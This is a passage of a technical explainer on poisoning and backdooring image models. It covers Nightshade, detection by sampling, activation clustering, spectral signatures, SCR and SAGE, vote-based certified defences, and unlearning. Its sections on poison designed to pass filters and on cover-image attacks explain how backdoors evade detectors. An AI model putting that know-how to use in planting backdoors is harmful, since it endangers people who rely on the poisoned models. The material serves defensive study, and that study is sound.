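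Peng and colleagues recommend that dataset creators state a retraction explicitly wherever the dataset or its derivatives remain available. For a poisoned dataset, a useful notice would stay at the old address and list the affected versions and the hashes of the bad files. Deleting everything can hinder an investigation, because teams need a reference copy to compare with their own. A private archive would give investigators access without making the poisoned files available to new users.

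### Artists who publish altered pictures

Some people publish poisoned pictures openly, for a reason many would consider legitimate. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their own work before they put it online. Each artist publishes single pictures rather than a dataset, and a company's scraper, a program that collects images from the web, gathers them into one.

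Nightshade's makers want to give artists some power over companies that use their work without permission. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes the tool as a defence against scrapers that ignore requests not to collect a site's content. The Markup's *Meet Nightshade a tool empowering artists to fight back against AI* (2023) describes the aim as levelling the playing field. A company that respects such requests never collects the pictures, so they pose no risk to it.

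The method is close to feature collision. The tool slightly changes the pixels in an artist's picture of a dog so that an image model's features for it resemble those of a cat, but leaves the caption unchanged. A generator that trains on enough such pictures starts drawing cats when a user asks for a dog. The captions match what a person sees in the pictures, although The Markup mentions mislabelled metadata as part of the attack.

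Researchers had thought that poisoning an image generator could require bad samples approaching 20% of the training set, which would be impractical with billions of pictures. Shan and colleagues observed that each subject has far fewer training pictures, typically thousands. They report that fewer than 100 altered pictures could control what SDXL, then Stable Diffusion's newest model, produced for one prompt. The damage also spread to related prompts, and attacks on a moderate number of separate prompts could degrade the model's output in general.

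These results show that the method can work in a laboratory, but a company can respond. LightShed, a tool that Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented in 2025, detects pictures altered by Nightshade and similar programs and removes much of the alteration. It learns what the changes look like from examples of altered pictures, which anyone can make because Nightshade is free to download. Artists therefore can't rely on altering a picture once to keep it protected. A malicious publisher who keeps the method secret would be harder to counter this way, because defenders would have no supply of examples.

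## Finding poisoned images and limiting their effect

Hash checks can't detect poison that was already in an image when it was first hashed. To find it, a team has to examine the images themselves or how a model responds to them.

### What a random sample can catch

If a share p of the pictures is poisoned and a reviewer opens m of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned picture is

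1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If 0.5% of the data is poisoned, as with 250 doctored stop signs among 50,000 pictures, a random sample of 200 pictures has about a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned picture. At 0.1%, the chance falls to 18%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to sample 598 pictures at the higher rate and 2,995 at the lower one.

The reviewer must also recognise the poison. If reviewers recognise a share r of the poisoned pictures they see, p in the formula becomes r · p. For a stop sign labelled "speed limit 60", r should be close to 1. Clean-label poison, which changes the image but keeps the label, is much harder to see. *SAGE* cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected pictures from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label poisons. If r is 14%, the chance of catching a poison in 200 pictures falls from 63% to 13%.

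Finding even one poisoned picture is still very useful, because the team then knows the target label and perhaps the trigger, and can search that class thoroughly. A sample with no poisoned pictures is weak evidence that the data is clean. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, 50 poisoned pictures were enough to plant a reliable backdoor. The road-sign store would contain that many at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and a sample of 200 would usually miss all of them.

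### Activation clustering

Statistical detectors check every picture, and most use a network's features instead of the raw pixels. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) relies on the fact that a backdoored network gives the same answer for different reasons. It labels a genuine speed-limit sign "speed limit 60" because of how the sign looks, but gives a doctored stop sign that label because it has recognised a stop sign and a yellow square. The two signs should therefore produce different features in the last hidden layer.

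The team first trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training picture through it and records the features it computes. For each label separately, a program compresses the features to ten numbers per picture and uses k-means to divide the pictures into two groups. K-means picks two centres, assigns each picture to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

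K-means produces two groups even when a class is clean, so the team has to decide whether one of them is poison. The quickest test is to compare their sizes. In the experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, or 70/30 at worst, while classes with 15% poison split 85/15. But a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71/29, almost the same as the most uneven clean class. Chen and colleagues got better results from a slower test, in which they retrained the network without one group and then used it to classify that group. If the new network classifies most of the pictures labelled "speed limit 60" as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

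On MNIST with 10% poison, the clustering put 99.97% of pictures in the right group, compared with 58.61% when it used raw pixels. On American road signs with a Post-it note as the trigger, the clustering made no mistakes when 15% or 33% of the class was poisoned. The researchers couldn't plant a working backdoor in the road-sign model at 10% or less, so they couldn't test the clustering at those rates.

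Activation clustering assumes that the poisoned pictures form a separate, smaller group. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the features don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. The method is also less reliable against newer attacks. In tests in *SAGE*, it reduced the success rate of one clean-label backdoor, Narcissus, from 91.2% to 4.3%, but lowered accuracy by five percentage points. Against another, Wicked-BadNets, which selects the most effective images to poison, the success rate fell only from 89.70% to 89.15%.

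### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also train a network on the suspect data and take one label at a time, but they give each picture a score. They calculate the average R̄ of the class's features, subtract it from each picture's features R(xᵢ), and find the direction v along which the results vary most. The score is

sᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

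Suppose a class has ten pictures, each with two features. In the nine clean pictures, the first feature is 0 and the second varies between −1 and 1, averaging 0. In the poisoned picture, the first feature is 10 and the second is 0. The class average is then (1, 0), and the first feature varies most. Each picture's score is its squared distance from the average along that feature, which is (0 − 1)² = 1 for each clean picture and (10 − 1)² = 81 for the poisoned one.

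The defender supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures, removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring pictures from every class, and retrains. With a limit of 250, the road-sign team would remove 375 pictures from each of its 25 classes. That is 9,375 pictures, almost a fifth of the dataset, and at least 9,125 of them would be clean.

Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups if

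‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here, the two μs are the groups' average features, ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. The squared distance between the averages must be at least 60σ² at 10% poison and 600σ² at 1%, so the proof requires poisoned pictures to stand out far more when there are fewer of them. The method may still work when the condition fails, but without a guarantee.

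The researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures with a small mark to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In nine of the 16 settings in their main results, the method removed every poisoned picture. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. In all 16 settings, the retrained model was within one percentage point of a model trained on clean data. The results are strong, but all the attacks used a fixed mark and false labels.

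### Poison designed to pass the filter

An attacker who knows how a filter scores pictures can look for poison that scores well. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three such attacks. All of them got past a broad range of filters, including some based on nearest neighbours, training loss and singular-value decomposition, the calculation that gives v in spectral signatures. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

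Many older attacks failed against the same filters because their designers hadn't considered filters. A high detection rate against old attacks therefore doesn't show that a filter will stop an attacker who has read about it. However, the experiments used text and attacks on general accuracy, so they don't show whether an image backdoor can be hidden in the same way.

Chen and colleagues argued that it would be difficult for an attacker to produce poison that looks normal to whatever network the victim trains, because their attacker doesn't control the network's design or training settings. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that clean and poisoned features separate under diverse existing attacks, then designed attacks that suppress the separation.

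Their attacker also puts the trigger on some extra pictures, called cover images, and leaves the correct labels on them. The trigger then no longer always predicts the target label, which weakens the signal that detectors look for. The attacker varies the trigger in the training pictures and uses it at full strength only in the test pictures, so that the backdoor still works. However, the attacker has to alter more pictures with this method.

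### SCR and trusted pictures

Newer detectors try to answer the objection by giving the defender information that the attacker lacks. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use a set of trusted clean pictures, normally 30 per class. For each suspect picture with features h, their program finds the mixture of trusted pictures from the same class that comes closest to it:

r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ

The hⱼ are the trusted pictures' features, and the weights αⱼ are never negative and add up to 1. The remainder r is the part that a weighted average of those features can't reproduce.

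Suppose two trusted speed-limit signs have features (2, 1) and (6, 1). A clean sign at (3, 1) is a mix of three parts of the first and one part of the second, so its remainder is (0, 0). Doctored stop signs at (3, 5) and (5, 5) both leave a remainder of (0, 4) because the same trigger shifted their features in the same direction.

SCR estimates this shared push for every class and examines only classes where it is unusually strong. Within those classes, it flags pictures whose remainders go further in the shared direction than expected from the trusted pictures' remainders.

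The researchers tested 12 backdoor attacks, four of them clean-label, mostly at poisoning rates of 1% or 5%. The table gives averages over the attacks for each dataset.

| Dataset | Attacks | Trusted pictures | Poisoned pictures found | Clean pictures flagged | Attack success after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 300 | 99.71% | 1.96% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 3,000 | 99.87% | 0.43% | 0.08% |
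| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 6,000 | 99.81% | 0.23% | 0.12% |

SCR always found at least 98% of the poison, while each of the eight other detectors tested failed badly against at least one attack on every dataset. SCR flagged nothing in unpoisoned data.

The false-alarm rates make the damage to the attacked class easy to overlook because they are shares of all clean pictures, while SCR flags pictures only in suspicious classes. If only the attacked class is suspicious, the CIFAR-10 rate means that SCR flags about a fifth of that class's clean pictures, and the Tiny ImageNet rate means that it flags nearly half. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the attacked class after retraining was 86.33%, compared with 89.89% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned pictures. Accuracy over all classes hardly changed. The road-sign team might similarly lose hundreds of genuine "speed limit 60" signs.

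The team would also need 750 trusted pictures, 30 for each of its 25 classes. If it picked 30 at random from a "speed limit 60" class containing 250 doctored stop signs, about three would be poisoned. Missing even these few could matter. *SAGE* cites tests of five earlier defences that relied on trusted pictures, and in those tests performance collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. SCR wasn't one of the five, but it also relies on trusted pictures.

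The 12 attacks include one of Qi and colleagues' designs, which uses cover images to evade detectors. SCR found at least 98.6% of its poison on every dataset, whereas one older detector found none on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that the 2022 method no longer works by itself. But that attack targets older detectors, and the paper leaves attacks designed to defeat SCR to an appendix. Yang and colleagues also assume a single target class. An attacker who poisoned many classes at once might make a strong shared push look normal, and the researchers list such attacks as future work.

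### SAGE and known poison

The method in *SAGE* needs far fewer verified pictures, but some of them must be poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it used two clean pictures from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. After an intrusion, a team might get confirmed poisons from the store's version history.

A network trained on a separate dataset calculates each picture's features. The program then compares a suspect picture i with every verified picture j and estimates the probability that it is poisoned:

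gᵢ = Σ_poisoned exp(τ · sim(i, j)) / Σ_all exp(τ · sim(i, j))

The term sim is the cosine similarity of the two pictures' features, and τ sets how much weight the closest matches get. The program removes the picture if the probability gᵢ is at least 0.5. With τ = 13, a picture with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean pictures gets a probability of about 0.83, so it is removed. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.7, the probability would be about 0.27 and the program would keep it.

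The researchers first tested three targeted clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, including feature collision and gradient matching, with 500 poisoned images each. On average, the program found at least 480 of them and wrongly flagged between 0.6% and 1.0% of the clean images. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. On Tiny ImageNet, the program found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though the attack success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

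Part of the fall in attack success may have a cause other than the removal of poisons. In one gradient-matching test, a rival defence called Deep k-NN found only 19 of the 500 poisons, but attack success dropped from 75% to 10%. The accuracy of the defended models also fell by about five percentage points, which is a lot for removing less than 2% of the data. The defended and undefended models may have differed in more than the pictures removed, so the counts of poisons found are more convincing than the attack success rates.

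Against clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, the method helped less. Each attack poisoned 10% of one class, or 1% of the dataset.

| Attack | Attack success without / with SAGE | Clean accuracy without / with SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.20% / 13.10% | 95.21% / 92.81% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.70% / 27.20% | 94.67% / 94.94% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.83% / 46.20% | 94.71% / 94.67% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.72% / 34.00% | 94.51% / 94.01% |

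A backdoor that works 46% of the time is still dangerous on a road. Another detector, FLARE, reduced the success rate of the three Wicked attacks to about 10% or less, but the resulting models classified only around 50% of clean images correctly.

The researchers discuss an attacker who knows the method but don't test one. They point out that the attacker wouldn't have the network that calculates the features or know which pictures the team will verify. They concede that this secrecy wouldn't prevent the attacker from making the poisons less similar to one another, though doing so might weaken the attack. Their argument needs testing because it resembles the one Chen and colleagues made in 2018 for a defence that Qi and colleagues later evaded.

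The two sets of results don't show which method is better, because the attacks and assumptions differ. SCR looks stronger against backdoors if a team has hundreds of trusted images. SAGE suits a team that has already found a few poisoned images and wants to find the rest.

### Voting among separately trained models

Another answer to Koh and colleagues' objection is to limit how much any one image can affect a prediction, instead of trying to find the poisoned ones. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote. For each prediction, the method gives a number of training images that an attacker could insert or delete with a guarantee that the prediction won't change, however the attacker designs the changes.

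A hash function assigns each picture and its label to one part of the training set, as *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) explains. The assignment depends only on that picture and label, so adding or deleting one picture affects only one part and the model trained on it, and therefore at most one vote.

Suppose the road-sign team trains 250 models. For one photograph, 150 vote "stop", 60 vote "speed limit 60" and 40 vote for other labels, so "stop" leads by 90 votes. Each inserted picture can move at most one vote from "stop" to "speed limit 60", which cuts the lead by two. After 45 insertions, the two labels could therefore be tied at 105 votes each. The method breaks ties in favour of the class that comes first in the list, so the result is guaranteed against 45 insertions if "stop" comes before "speed limit 60", and against 44 if it comes after.

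Altering a picture in place does more damage because it can affect two models. The altered version usually has a different hash value and goes to another part, so the change counts as one deletion and one insertion. Each alteration can then reduce the lead by four votes. After 22 alterations, "stop" still wins by at least 106 votes to 104, but the 23rd could reverse the result.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The team would count the votes for a photograph of a stop sign with the yellow square on it. A large lead for "stop" means that a few poisoned pictures can't have changed the result. But the guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so it may still be wrong if the models would have been wrong without any poison.

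Dividing the data reduces accuracy. With 250 parts, each road-sign model learns from about 200 pictures, or eight per class, instead of all 50,000. Fewer parts would give better models but fewer votes, and so a smaller possible lead. Training needn't take much longer in total, since the 250 models together process as many pictures per epoch as one model trained on all 50,000. Using the models takes more computation, because each photograph has to go through all 250 of them. That would be a serious problem for a car that has to read signs in real time.

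On MNIST, whose digits are easy to learn from small samples, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half the test images against more than 500 insertions. On CIFAR-10, they could do so against only nine. Nine insertions correspond to four altered pictures, while the main test of the checkerboard attack described earlier used 20. The guarantee is therefore too small to cover many published attacks on ordinary photographs. A larger attack may still fail, but the vote count can't prove that it will.

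*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method and strengthens its guarantee by using each picture to train several models in a planned way. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, if its conjecture is true, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible protection when they use the most data-efficient way of learning. Better guarantees would then have to come mainly from models that learn well from fewer pictures, rather than from cleverer voting.

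### Removing the pictures and retraining

Once a team has identified the poisoned images, it can delete them and train a new model from scratch. In the SCR experiments, this reduced average attack success to below 1% on all three datasets. When the researchers instead removed the same number of random images from each class, attack success stayed between about 60% and 94%.

*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cites earlier research showing that retraining fails when unidentified poison stays in the data, because the new model learns the backdoor again. A filter that catches 90% of 500 poisoned images leaves 50, which might be enough for a new backdoor, depending on the attack. In Tran and colleagues' experiment, 57 leftover poisoned images had almost no effect. Rolling the data store back to a version from before the attack may avoid the problem.

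Retraining a road-sign classifier on 50,000 pictures takes fairly little computing. Retraining a model on hundreds of millions of pictures takes far more, so its owner has a strong reason to repair the existing model instead. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training examples from a finished model. Ideally, the result is equivalent to a model retrained without those examples, as *Delta-Influence* (2024) explains. Interest in unlearning grew with privacy laws that let people ask for their data to be deleted, and researchers have since applied it to poisoning.

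Chen and colleagues repaired an MNIST model whose training data was 33% poisoned. They corrected the labels on the poisoned pictures and trained the model further on those pictures alone. Error on tests that included triggered digits fell from over 31% to at most 1.6% for each digit reported. The repair took 14 epochs on the relabelled pictures, while retraining from scratch took 80 on the full data. But they had already found nearly all the poison before the repair. The repair also can't work in this form for clean-label poison, whose labels are already correct.

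*MUBox* (2025) tests a wider range of unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 or 5,000 flipped labels or 5,000 pictures carrying a backdoor. The tests favor the methods by assuming that the owner already knows which pictures are poisoned. Even so, how well the methods removed the poison's effect varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack, so identifying every poisoned picture doesn't ensure that unlearning will work. One method could no longer maintain the model's accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

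Owners usually have only a partial list of the poisoned images. Schoepf and Foster designed their method for that situation, and it reduced accuracy on clean images by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the older method it builds on. The smaller loss makes repair more practical, but it doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

The road-sign team can measure this backdoor's attack success rate in the repaired model, because the poisoned pictures it found show the trigger. This is much harder when the trigger is different in every picture, and Abbasi and colleagues say many classical defences struggle with such triggers. Retraining on data from before the attack is then safer than relying on a repair the team can't properly check.
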